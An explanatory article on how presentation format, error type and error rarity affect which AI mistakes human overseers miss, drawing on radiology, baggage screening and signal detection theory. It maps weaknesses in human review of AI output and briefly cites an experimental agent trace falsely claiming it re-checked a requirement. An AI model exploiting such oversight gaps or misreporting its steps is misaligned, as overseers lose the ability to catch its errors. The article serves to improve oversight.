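# How the format of material shown to human overseers changes which AI errors they catch

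## How an overseer's misses are measured

Human oversight of AI means having people check what an AI system produces before it takes effect, or soon enough afterwards to undo it. The overseer, or reviewer, can accept the output, correct it or reject it. The European Union's AI Act requires such a person for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the job into monitoring outputs for signs of trouble and intervening when the signs warrant it. One of its examples is a radiologist who corrects the errors in an AI-generated report on a patient. Overseers miss some errors, and which ones they miss depends partly on how the material is presented.

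Some physicians now answer patients' online messages by editing AI-written drafts. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary detail in the drafts can add to their editing. In 2025, Biro and colleagues simulated the task with 20 primary care physicians. Each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained a factual error or a harmful omission. PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts on average. Only one physician addressed all four, yet 90% of the group called the drafts trustworthy. According to the clinical reference service epocrates, physicians sent 35 to 45% of the flawed drafts without any edits. In the remaining misses, they edited the draft without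 correcting the error.

Format means everything about how those drafts reached the physicians, as distinct from what the drafts said. It includes the medium, the wording and layout, the time available for each item, and any machine-added marks. It also includes the share of flawed items in the queue, because the same faulty draft can appear after three sound ones or after three hundred. A change of format leaves the answer and its errors unchanged. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) met this condition in an experiment where overseers judged restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The recommendation and the reviews stayed the same, while the experimenters varied whether each review was labeled with its restaurant's name and how detailed a trace accompanied the recommendation. A trace is the record of steps and reasons that an AI agent, a system that carries out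 multi-step tasks by itself, shows its user. The overseers were language models, so the results do not transfer directly to people, but the design would suit human reviewers equally well.

Most of what researchers know about human misses comes from occupations older than AI oversight. Radiologists, baggage screeners and proofreaders all search long runs of mostly sound material for something wrong. An experimenter can know the right answer beforehand, either from a biopsy or from having put the weapon in the bag or the misspelling in the text. Eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays go back more than four decades, as Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019) recount in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, and similar work exists on luggage screening.

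These tasks differ from AI review in ways that could matter considerably. A lung nodule has a location in the image and a roughly familiar appearance, whereas a false sentence in an AI answer may look just like the sentences around it, and the evidence against it may be in a document the reviewer has not opened. Proofreading is closer in medium, but a misspelling is visible in the text itself. Unlike someone reading an X-ray, a code reviewer can run the material to see whether it fails, and the overseer of an agent may be reading about actions that have already taken effect. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) warns that lessons from flat films may apply only loosely to newer kinds of scan, and code review differs from reading films much more than those scans do.

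### Sensitivity and criterion

Each item in a review queue is either sound or flawed, and the reviewer either flags it or passes it. The hit rate H is the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags, and the miss rate, 1 − H, is the share of flawed items that the reviewer passes. The false alarm rate F is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. The miss rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer can get a miss rate of zero by flagging every item.

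Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, turns the two rates into two more informative quantities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for human oversight, and Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use it to score how well job candidates check AI-assisted work. The theory supposes that each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Sound items give little on average and flawed items give more, but both vary, so the two bell curves overlap. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

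d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z(p) gives the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(0.5) is 0. Ninety per cent lies to the left of 1.28, so z(0.9) is 1.28 and, by symmetry, z(0.1) is −1.28. A reviewer with a criterion above zero wants strong evidence before flagging, while one with a criterion below zero flags readily.

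Take two reviewers with different habits.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 2% |
| z(H) | 1.28 | 0.52 |
| z(F) | −1.28 | −2.05 |
| d′ | about 2.56 | about 2.58 |
| c | 0 | about 0.76 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 30% |

Reviewers A and B tell flawed work from sound work equally well, but B misses three times as many errors because B needs more evidence before flagging anything. Comparing them by accuracy alone can make B look like the better reviewer. In a queue of 1,000 drafts with 100 flawed ones, A makes 10 misses and 90 false alarms, for an accuracy of 90%, while B makes 30 misses and 18 false alarms, for an accuracy of 95.2%. If half of the drafts were flawed, A would still score 90%, but B would drop to 84%. This calculation assumes that each reviewer's miss and false-alarm rates stay fixed, but real reviewers tend to miss a larger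 share of errors when errors become rare, which is called the prevalence effect.

An organisation's response to misses should depend on whether they come from a low d′ or a high c. When d′ is low, reviewers have trouble telling good work from bad, and they need better evidence or a clearer display of it. When c is high, they can tell the difference about as well as anyone but let doubtful items through, so changing the instructions or the burden of flagging may be enough. A format can affect either quantity. The language models that Chen and colleagues tested caught between 99.3 and 100% of planted errors whatever trace they saw, and in 98% of those catches they named the requirement that the recommendation violated. False alarms varied much more. The most susceptible model wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no trace and 96% with detailed traces. The review that exposed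 the error was always on screen, so the experiment does not show what a long trace does when the evidence is harder to find.

Both formulas are equal-variance estimators, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) specifies. They assume that the evidence from flawed items is no more spread out than the evidence from sound ones. This assumption probably fails to some degree in practice because AI errors range from obvious to nearly invisible, so small differences in d′ between reviewers with very different criteria deserve little weight.

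Small samples cause a more practical difficulty. If a reviewer catches every error, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which Chen and colleagues apply. It adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of flawed items, and does the same for false alarms and sound items. The physician who caught all four flawed replies in Biro's simulation would get a corrected hit rate of 4.5 out of 5, or 90%, and a colleague who caught three would get 70%. A single catch therefore changes the hit rate by 20 percentage points, which is the whole difference between reviewer A and reviewer B.

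The analyst must also decide what counts as an error before counting hits. This is easy for a wrong dosage, but Langer and colleagues apply the theory to unfair outputs as well, which requires choosing a standard of fairness. The same decision by a reviewer could be a hit under one standard and a false alarm under another.

### Where a miss arises

Researchers in radiology have used eye movements to study what went wrong in particular misses, which d′ and c do not measure. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded where clinicians looked while they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small spots that can be cancers, and sorted the misses into three groups. As Wu and Wolfe describe the scheme, in a search error the clinician's eyes never land on the nodule. In a recognition error they land on it briefly and move on. In a decision error they stay on it or keep returning, but the clinician still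 does not report it. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

The same division applies to an AI answer. Suppose an AI system drafts a brief on a company's quarterly results and mistakenly gives the previous quarter's revenue.

| Source of the miss | On the X-ray | In the AI-drafted brief |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The radiologist never looks at the part of the lung behind the collarbone, where the nodule is | The reviewer reads the summary and never reaches the revenue line |
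| Recognition | The radiologist's eyes cross the nodule, which passes for a blood vessel | The reviewer reads the figure and does not register that it belongs to another quarter |
| Decision | The radiologist studies the spot and judges it to be an old scar | The reviewer finds the figure oddly low, puts it down to a weak quarter and approves the brief |

Recognition can fail even when people look at the object. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched stacks of lung scans for nodules. The last case included a picture of a gorilla, and 20 of the radiologists did not notice it. Those 20 had rested their eyes on the gorilla for about a third of a second on average, so most of them had looked at it.

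Reviewers cannot reliably report where they looked. In another study that Wu and Wolfe describe, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on the 12 places where they thought their eyes had rested. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. So even a reviewer's sincere claim to have checked a paragraph is weak evidence that they did.

The weak point of eye tracking is the cut-off in gaze time that separates recognition errors from decision errors. The early X-ray work set it at 600 milliseconds on or near the nodule, and a later group used 1,000. Brunyé and colleagues object that a long look can also mean that the viewer is struggling to make out the target, which would be a failure of recognition. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, a review of searches with several targets, adds that different abnormalities take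 different times to recognise, so a single cut-off will misclassify some misses. Other methods divide the errors differently. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* puts perceptual errors, in which the radiologist fails to identify a visible abnormality, at 60 to 80% of the total, whereas search and recognition errors together made up only 55% in the nodule study. Part of the gap may come from the records used, since a written report looks the same whether the radiologist overlooked a spot or silently dismissed it. The proportions are rough, but it seems safe to conclude that a large share of misses happen after the eyes have reached the target, and a format that only steers the eyes will not prevent those.

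### Wrong statements, omissions and faulty steps

Errors also differ in what a reviewer must do to catch them. The simplest kind is a statement that is false. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* audited 50 AI-drafted emergency department notes and found one such error, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked with that draft removed it.

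An omission is an error in which something is missing but nothing on the page is wrong. The same audit found six omissions. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, points out that reviewers have particular trouble with omissions because they must recognise what is absent. Omissions are also common. A 2026 evaluation by Grolleau and colleagues, cited in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, found them in 25 of 100 AI-written clinical summaries and found invented content in two. But not every gap is an error. When the six physicians in the emergency department study wrote notes for the same cases by hand, they left out the same items 21 times out of 36.

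The remaining kind of error is a faulty step behind a plausible result. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment with financial briefs in which some drafts contained one wrong figure, such as a number from an outdated period or another company's accounts, or a margin calculated from the wrong numerator. The reviewer was an AI model, and the experimenters limited how many figures it could look up in the original filings. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine, which was enough to cover every line. A human expert might have found some of the figures suspicious on sight, but the result suggests how little a finished page can reveal about this kind of error. It also extends the idea of a search error, because the place where the reviewer failed to look may be outside the page. A trace is not a safe substitute for the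 source either. In the restaurant experiment, one version of the trace included a false statement that the assistant had re-examined the requirement its recommendation violated.

### Equal miss rates, different errors

Misses have several sources and errors come in several kinds, so the total miss rate can stay the same while the mix of misses changes. Medical imaging offers direct evidence on the sources. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that decision errors are the most common type of miss in chest X-rays, but made up a fairly small proportion in a study of lung cancer screening with CT, which shows the chest as a stack of slices. In a virtual flight through a three-dimensional model of the colon, most misses were recognition errors and almost none were search errors. The comparison is loose because the tasks and readers differed as well as the displays.

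In a hypothetical AI review queue containing 100 errors, reviewers see the material either as finished prose or as a list of claims with the source beside each one.

| Kind of error | In the queue | Missed in prose | Missed in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements | 60 | 9 | 3 |
| Omissions | 25 | 12 | 22 |
| Faulty steps | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 30 |

Reviewers miss 30% of errors with both the list and the prose. The list puts each wrong claim next to its refutation but gives reviewers little reason to look for omissions. A hospital should therefore prefer the list if it is worried about invented procedures, and the prose if it is worried about a missing allergy warning.

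The mix of error types also matters when two people check the same work, one in each format. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 30% of 30%, or nine of 100 errors. Calculating the overlap separately for each type gives about 14, roughly 11 of them omissions, because both reviewers are weak on omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found a similar pattern among AI reviewers. The best single system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions.

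## Why rare errors are missed more often

The prevalence effect is a rise in the miss rate as errors become rarer. Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain an error or, in an experiment, a target such as a weapon or a tumour. Most of the evidence for the effect comes from visual search experiments. The total number of misses can still fall as errors become rarer, even though the miss rate rises. A reviewer who misses 10% of 500 errors lets 50 through, while one who misses 30% of ten errors lets three through.

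The effect of rarity is easy to confuse with the effect of tiredness. Psychologists have long known that people who monitor a display for occasional signals are more likely to miss a signal when signals are infrequent. Those signals were brief, so a short lapse of attention was enough to miss one. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, points out that images in a screening task stay on view until the expert chooses to move on. The vigilance decrement, the fall in detection as a spell of monitoring goes on, depends on time spent at the task, whereas prevalence is the share of items that contain something to find.

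### Rare tools in crowded pictures

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner prompted much of the later research with a short 2005 paper, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. They asked volunteers with no screening experience to look for tools in pictures of jumbled, overlapping objects, which imitated the ambiguity of an X-rayed suitcase. The volunteers had unlimited time to answer and received feedback. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. False alarms became less common as misses rose. Experiments at low prevalence are laborious because a volunteer who views 2,000 pictures at 1% prevalence sees only 20 tools, so each miss changes their miss rate by five percentage points.

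In another condition, the experimenters mixed tools of different frequencies in one search. Targets overall were not rare, but the volunteers missed 11% of the common tools, 25% of a rarer kind and 52% of the rarest. A general habit of answering "absent" cannot explain this, because the volunteers often had reason to answer "present". Searching for several things at once is harder in itself, so the 52% is not comparable with the 30% from the simpler search. The gap between rare and common tools within the mixed search is better evidence of the effect of rarity. Godwin and colleagues (2010), in *Relative Prevalence*, also found an effect of prevalence when people searched for two targets at once, one present in 45% of displays and the other in 5%.

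### Two thresholds

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that two thresholds shift when people search for rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a leading account. The identification threshold is the amount of evidence a person needs before calling an object a target. The quitting threshold is how long the person will search an image before declaring it clear. A baggage screener checks one object after another until one passes the identification threshold or the time runs out. When threats become rare, the screener demands more evidence and quits sooner. The screener now takes a doubtful outline for an umbrella handle, though they would have called it a knife when threats were more common, and may quit before reaching another knife in the corner of the bag.

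When errors are rare, it is partly reasonable for reviewers to demand more evidence before flagging one. Suppose an odd-looking figure is ten times as likely to appear in a flawed draft as in a sound one. If half of the drafts in the queue are flawed, a draft with such a figure has a 91% chance of being flawed. If only one draft in a hundred is flawed, the chance is about 9%. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) say this response to rarity is probably adaptive in most natural circumstances, but they doubt that it suits medical screening, where a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm.

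The two thresholds affect d′ and c differently. Suppose reviewer A, who catches 90% of flawed drafts and flags 10% of sound ones, starts reading only half of each draft. If errors and false alarms are spread evenly through the text, A now catches 45% and flags 5%, so d′ falls from 2.56 to about 1.52. If A instead reads everything but requires more evidence before flagging, c rises and d′ does not change. Early quitting alone should therefore make reviewers look both less sensitive and more reluctant to flag.

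Wolfe and Van Wert also simulated a baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target. According to the abstract that Schneier reproduces in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, the criterion shifted in the opposite direction from when targets were rare, and false alarms rose. "Present" was now the usual answer, but people did not give it any faster. This suggests that people don't miss rare targets merely because they give the usual answer quickly, since that habit should have sped up "present" answers too.

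Eye movements support the idea of early quitting. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, reports that searchers look at fewer objects per image as prevalence falls. Looking at fewer objects would add to the search errors in Kundel and colleagues' scheme for X-rays. But early quitting cannot explain the 2005 mixed condition, because a person who does not know whether a picture contains a rare tool or a common one cannot quit sooner for the rare one. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) makes a related case for dynamic search, in which people watch a changing display and have no single image to finish. So people probably do quit earlier when targets are rare, but they must also be less ready to notice or accept things they seldom see.

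### Hasty key presses

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued, more optimistically, that people often do see the rare target, but only after pressing the key for "absent". Twenty young adults looked for a tool among pictures of toys, clothing, birds, and fruit and vegetables. Before each set of 200 displays, they saw a message giving the prevalence of targets as high, medium or low. Ten of them could press an extra key during the next display to reverse their previous answer.

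| Displays with a tool | Missed, correction allowed | Missed, no correction | False alarms, no correction | d′, no correction | c, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 10% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The last two columns come from putting the group averages into the formulas for d′ and c. Sensitivity (d′) barely changes, while the criterion (c) more than doubles. The false alarm rates are based on only about seven, four and six wrong key presses across ten people, so d′ is stable partly by chance.

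Before making any corrections, the participants with the extra key had missed 8%, 19% and 27% of the tools, much like those without it. They then used the key almost entirely to correct misses. Participants without the key slowed down by an average of 161 milliseconds after missing a rare tool, even though the experimenters gave no feedback, which suggests that they often knew they had missed it. They had also been answering faster just before a miss than just before a hit.

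Fleck and Mitroff's result suggests that a high criterion can reflect a habit of pressing "absent" rather than a deliberate demand for more evidence. Someone with that habit will miss targets and will also press "present" by mistake less often, so d′ and c look the same in either case. But their conclusion that prevalence has no influence once people can correct themselves is too strong. The miss rate with correction still rose from 4% to 10%, and with ten people and 20 rare targets each, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

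Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. They gave people the same chance to correct themselves while searching X-ray images of bags, and the prevalence effect persisted. The results probably differ because of the pictures. A hammer among birds and toys is hard to mistake once someone has looked at it, so many of the remaining misses will be slips of the hand. In an X-rayed bag, objects overlap and a weapon can resemble something harmless, so a person may never recognise it, and a second chance to answer is then little help.

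Misses also stayed relatively high when Wolfe's group tried to slow volunteers down by giving them "speeding tickets" for answering too fast. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that the volunteers may have waited before starting to search, which would have delayed their answers without lengthening their searches.

Outside the laboratory, hasty key presses matter more when the work is fast. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that they explain many misses in radiology, where readers typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, compared with under three seconds per display in their experiment. Airport screeners work closer to the experiment's pace, at three to five seconds a bag. By the same reasoning, a programmer who approves an AI agent's commands with a single key is more likely to make this kind of slip than a physician who edits a letter to a patient.

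### Radiologists and airport screeners

Laboratory volunteers have little at stake, so the effect might disappear among trained people doing real work. Evans and colleagues tested this in an urban hospital's breast-screening service. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists who had consented to the study. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that a case did not belong. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where the prevalence was 50%.

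The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were all visible, since at least one of the six laboratory readers found each of them, and all six readers found seven of them. False alarms were less frequent in the clinic, at 20% against 27%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Applying the formulas to these rates gives a criterion of about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists did require more evidence when cancer was rare. Their d′ also looks lower in the clinic, at 1.37 compared with 1.79 in the laboratory. Early quitting could cause this drop, but 50 cancers are too few to show that it did.

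Evans and colleagues admit that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the clinic, the readers believed they were deciding about patients, while in the laboratory they knew they were in a study and that finding a cancer would not affect anyone's treatment. A cleaner comparison is nearly impossible, because radiologists would immediately notice if half the women in a clinic had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal cases. The researchers argue that readers should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have reduced misses in the clinic. This is a fair answer to the worry about motivation, but it does not address the possibility that readers flag cases more readily in a laboratory because a false alarm there sends no healthy woman for further tests.

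The 30% figure is also not the hospital's ordinary miss rate. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* explains that the researchers chose the cases specially, and that some of the scans came from women whose cancer an earlier reader had overlooked. Wolfe nevertheless suggests that low prevalence may cause perhaps half of the errors in breast screening, which is a large claim to base mainly on one comparison with a known confound.

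Evans and other colleagues had already found a similar pattern among cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer. In 2013, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested newly trained airport screeners on five sets of bags. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that threats were plentiful in the fourth set and scarce in the others. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. The carry-over is promising as a remedy, but it makes the experiment a less clear test of the effect of prevalence, because practice could also have improved performance on the later sets.

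A 2003 laboratory study of radiologists by Gur and colleagues seems to conflict with this. It found that prevalence did not change the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a common measure of diagnostic accuracy. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the probability that a reader finds a randomly chosen diseased case more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. A reader can rank cases very well and still set the threshold for reporting them too high. Fleck and Mitroff cite the result as a reason to think that prevalence matters little in radiology, but it does not establish whether the miss rate changed. When Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, which Evans and colleagues consider consistent with a shift in threshold.

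*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima et al., 2013) is harder to reconcile with the prevalence effect. People searched medical images for lesions of differing frequency, and even novices did not miss the rare ones more often. Nakashima and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy, since people made relatively few errors overall. If so, the effect depends on the images being somewhat ambiguous, which would also fit the contrast between Fleck and Mitroff's photographs and Van Wert's bags.

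### Targets far below 1%

Many real targets are much rarer than those in these laboratory experiments. According to the abstract of *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, about 0.5% of screening mammograms show cancer, and fewer than 0.05% show one particular sign of it, a distortion in the structure of the breast tissue. To get enough trials for that study, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) drew on millions from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players inspect bags for forbidden objects.

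Of the 78 forbidden items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, the Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The detection rate closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92). On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold drop in frequency lowers the detection rate by the same number of percentage points, so a drop from 1% to 0.1% would lower it as much as a drop from 10% to 1%.

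As in the mixed condition of the 2005 study, players of the game looked for common and rare items in the same search. The game also has weaknesses that the laboratory experiments avoid. Only the players' scores were at stake. The rare items were different objects from the common ones, so some may simply have been harder to recognise, and players had little chance to learn what an ultra-rare item looked like. Rare things are usually unfamiliar in real work as well, so the 27% is useful as a warning, though less useful as a measure of the effect of rarity alone.

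### The combined evidence

In July 2026, Caruso and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a condition with low target prevalence (1 to 30%) and one with a prevalence of 40 to 60%. They report the differences as Hedges' g, in standard deviations. They subtract the low-prevalence score from the higher-prevalence score, so a negative value means the score was higher when targets were rare.

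| | Average difference (g) | 95% confidence interval | Range expected in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
| Sensitivity | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

People wanted considerably more evidence before reporting a rare target. The 1.80 is relative to the spread of participants' scores and does not mean that c itself rose by 1.80. The change in sensitivity was small and not statistically significant, though the last column shows that sensitivity may still change in particular tasks. Early quitting alone should reduce d′, so the near-zero average change suggests that early quitting contributes less to the laboratory effect than the demand for more evidence does. This is my own inference, and it is tentative because hasty key presses can produce the same pattern.

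The criterion shift was 0.97 larger (confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86) in experiments that told participants after every trial whether they were right than in experiments without feedback. Caruso and colleagues reason that when targets are rare, nearly all of the feedback confirms a correct "absent" response, which teaches people to expect no target. Feedback summaries at the end of a block of trials had no detectable effect, but all six estimates came from a single publication. The result for trial-by-trial feedback would be weak evidence on its own, because it was one of only two significant findings among 24 regressions, and chance alone would produce about one at the usual 5% level.

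Direct comparisons make it more credible that feedback contributes to the prevalence effect. Song and Wolfe found the effect in detecting road hazards only when they gave feedback, and Lyu and colleagues found the same with experts and novices identifying abnormal blood cells. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, reports that misses in a letter search did not reliably change with prevalence when participants got no feedback. Fleck and Mitroff's participants, however, missed 31% of rare tools without feedback, but an on-screen message had told them that tools would be rare. The effect seems to depend on people expecting few targets, and feedback is one way they learn to expect this.

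The other significant finding was that the criterion shift grew with the gap in prevalence, by 0.054 for each percentage point. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Neither the type of image nor the time limit made a clear difference, although too few experiments used simple shapes to judge those.

The average of 1.80 is probably too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which is a common sign that weak or null results have gone unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think differences in design are a more likely cause, and point out that the whole range of effects expected in a new study is negative. Their argument supports the effect's existence better than its size. They also left out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects because the original publications gave too little data.

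Most of the low-prevalence conditions fell between 2 and 5%, and few were below 1%. The evidence supports two very different predictions for rates below 1%. If the criterion keeps moving by 0.054 per percentage point, a drop from 1% to 0.1% adds a negligible 0.05 or so to the shift, while the logarithmic curve from Airport Scanner implies a large further loss. Which prediction is closer to the truth will matter a great deal as AI errors become rarer.

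### From images to AI-written text

All 29 publications in the meta-analysis concern visual search. Even in the letter searches, people look for a shape, such as a T among Ls, and don't have to understand a sentence. The physicians in Biro's simulation had to understand the replies they checked, and they missed two thirds of the flawed ones at a prevalence of 22%. Wolfe's volunteers missed only 16% of tools at a prevalence of 10%, so rarity cannot be the main reason for the physicians' misses. Rarity might add to the misses in a real inbox with fewer flawed drafts, but the simulation used only one prevalence, so its results can't be used to estimate by how much.

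The shift in criterion is the part of the effect most likely to carry over to the review of AI output, because it depends more on what people expect than on what they see. A reviewer who has approved 200 sound briefs has some reason to think that an odd revenue figure in the next one is correct. A vendor's assurance that the system is 99% accurate might have the same effect as Fleck and Mitroff's on-screen message.

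The mixed search also suggests that an AI system's overall error rate is the wrong number to look at. In the clinical summaries that Grolleau and colleagues evaluated, the prevalence was 25% for omissions and 2% for invented content, and the frequent omissions might do little to keep a reviewer alert to an invented diagnosis. This is a guess based on results with pictures of tools, and the two kinds of error differ in difficulty as well as frequency.

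Early quitting is harder to apply to reviewing written drafts. Most reviewers presumably read a short reply to a patient to the end, but they have more freedom in how many of its claims they check against the record. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* caught more wrong figures the more figures it could look up. A human reviewer who looked up fewer figures as drafts came to seem reliable could therefore miss many more errors while still reading every word. The search experiments did not test this, because everything participants needed was in the image.

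The effect might also disappear or reverse when people review AI text. Reviewers often do not learn which of their approvals were mistakes, and Caruso and colleagues warn that experiments with constant feedback may overstate the effect for such work. Judging whether a sentence is accurate may also be more like sorting items into categories than searching a picture. When Levari and colleagues made one category rarer in sorting tasks without feedback, people widened their idea of what belonged in it. In a task with written research proposals, participants began to reject more innocuous proposals as unethical when clearly unethical ones became scarce. A reviewer who did the same would respond to AI drafts with fewer errors by flagging trivial problems, which would raise false alarms and might reduce misses.

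A direct test would put the same faulty drafts into two queues, one with 50% faulty drafts and the other with 1%, and give reviewers of both queues the same information and feedback. With 50 faulty drafts, the 1% queue would need 4,950 sound ones. The need for so many sound cases also kept Evans and colleagues from running their low-prevalence condition in a laboratory.

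## Feedback and planted errors

Accurate feedback after every item can make people miss more rare targets, because nearly every message confirms that there was nothing to find. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 AI drafts, ten of which contain an error, and like reviewer B misses 30% of the errors and flags 2% of the sound drafts. A reviewer who is told the right answer after each draft will get about 970 confirmations that a draft was sound and seven that it contained an error. They will also get about 23 corrections, of which about 20 will be for flagging a sound draft and only three for missing an error.

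Caruso and colleagues suspect that people pick up the habit unintentionally. Delayed feedback is known to disrupt implicit learning but not deliberate learning, which would fit their meta-analysis, where end-of-block summaries had no detectable effect. The evidence on summaries is limited, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

### Reviewers who never learn what they missed

In sorting tasks run by Levari and colleagues (2018), people who got no feedback widened a category as it became rarer, an effect called prevalence-induced concept change. For example, someone sorting dots that range from purple to blue starts to call purplish dots blue once clearly blue ones are scarce. The criterion falls, whereas in the prevalence effect it rises. This may happen because a long run of "no" answers makes people doubt their own idea of what they are looking for.

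Lyu and colleagues (2021) found that people widened the rare category when they received no feedback, but adding feedback made them reluctant to use the category.

The results from visual search are less symmetrical. Cox had people look for a T among Ls, with a T in 80% of displays in one block and 20% in the other. With feedback, 106 participants missed more Ts in the 20% block and spent less time on displays without one. A separate group of 98 got no feedback and showed neither change reliably, but raised more false alarms when Ts were rare. In the studies of road hazards and blood cells, by contrast, withholding feedback removed the prevalence effect without reliably reversing it, and Wolfe found only a weak reversal when people classified skin lesions. A smaller prevalence effect without feedback seems fairly safe to expect, but extra flagging much less so.

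Most people who review AI output never learn what they missed, so they are closer to the group without feedback. A physician who approves a reply with a missing warning, for example, may hear nothing more about it. But silence could sometimes work like feedback, because a programmer who approves an AI agent's command and sees it run without trouble gets something close to a confirmation, even if the damage appears a week later. Some reviewers also have to defend their flags to the person who wanted the work approved, so they hear about their false alarms but not their misses. They might end up with a higher criterion than people who get full feedback, though none of these experiments tested this.

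Reviewers can widen a category of error only if its boundary is vague. "Misleading" and "unprofessional" have vague boundaries, whereas a drug dose usually either matches the prescription or does not. A reviewer who sees increasingly good drafts might therefore become fussier about tone without getting better at catching wrong doses.

### Remedies tested in the laboratory

Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried seven ways of reducing the misses, and most failed. Slowing people down with "speeding tickets" did not help. Putting two people on the same search was disappointing because when one missed a target, the other tended to miss it too, as Chen and Howe (2016) point out in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Researchers disagree about how to interpret that result, and some later papers cite the same work as evidence that a second reader does help.

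Adding a second, more frequent target improved detection of a rare target only when the two were similar. A common tool helped people detect a rare tool, but a water bottle in 44% of the displays did not help them detect a gun in 1% of the displays. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, do not count even the improvement with tools as a success.

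Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that later attempts by other groups went little better. In one, researchers used eye tracking to show people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at, but people searched no more thoroughly. Taylor and colleagues did eliminate the prevalence effect by asking people to pick the item in each display that looked most like the target, instead of asking whether a target was there. Airport screeners could not use this instruction, because they would have to pick out a suspect object in every bag. The prevalence effect came back when Gillies and Kosovicheva also asked people whether the item they had chosen was a target.

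The idea may suit AI review better than baggage screening. A reviewer could pick the shakiest claim in each draft and check it against the source document instead of relying on a second impression. This would require only one lookup per draft, but it would do little to catch omissions, because the reviewer would be checking only claims that appear in the draft.

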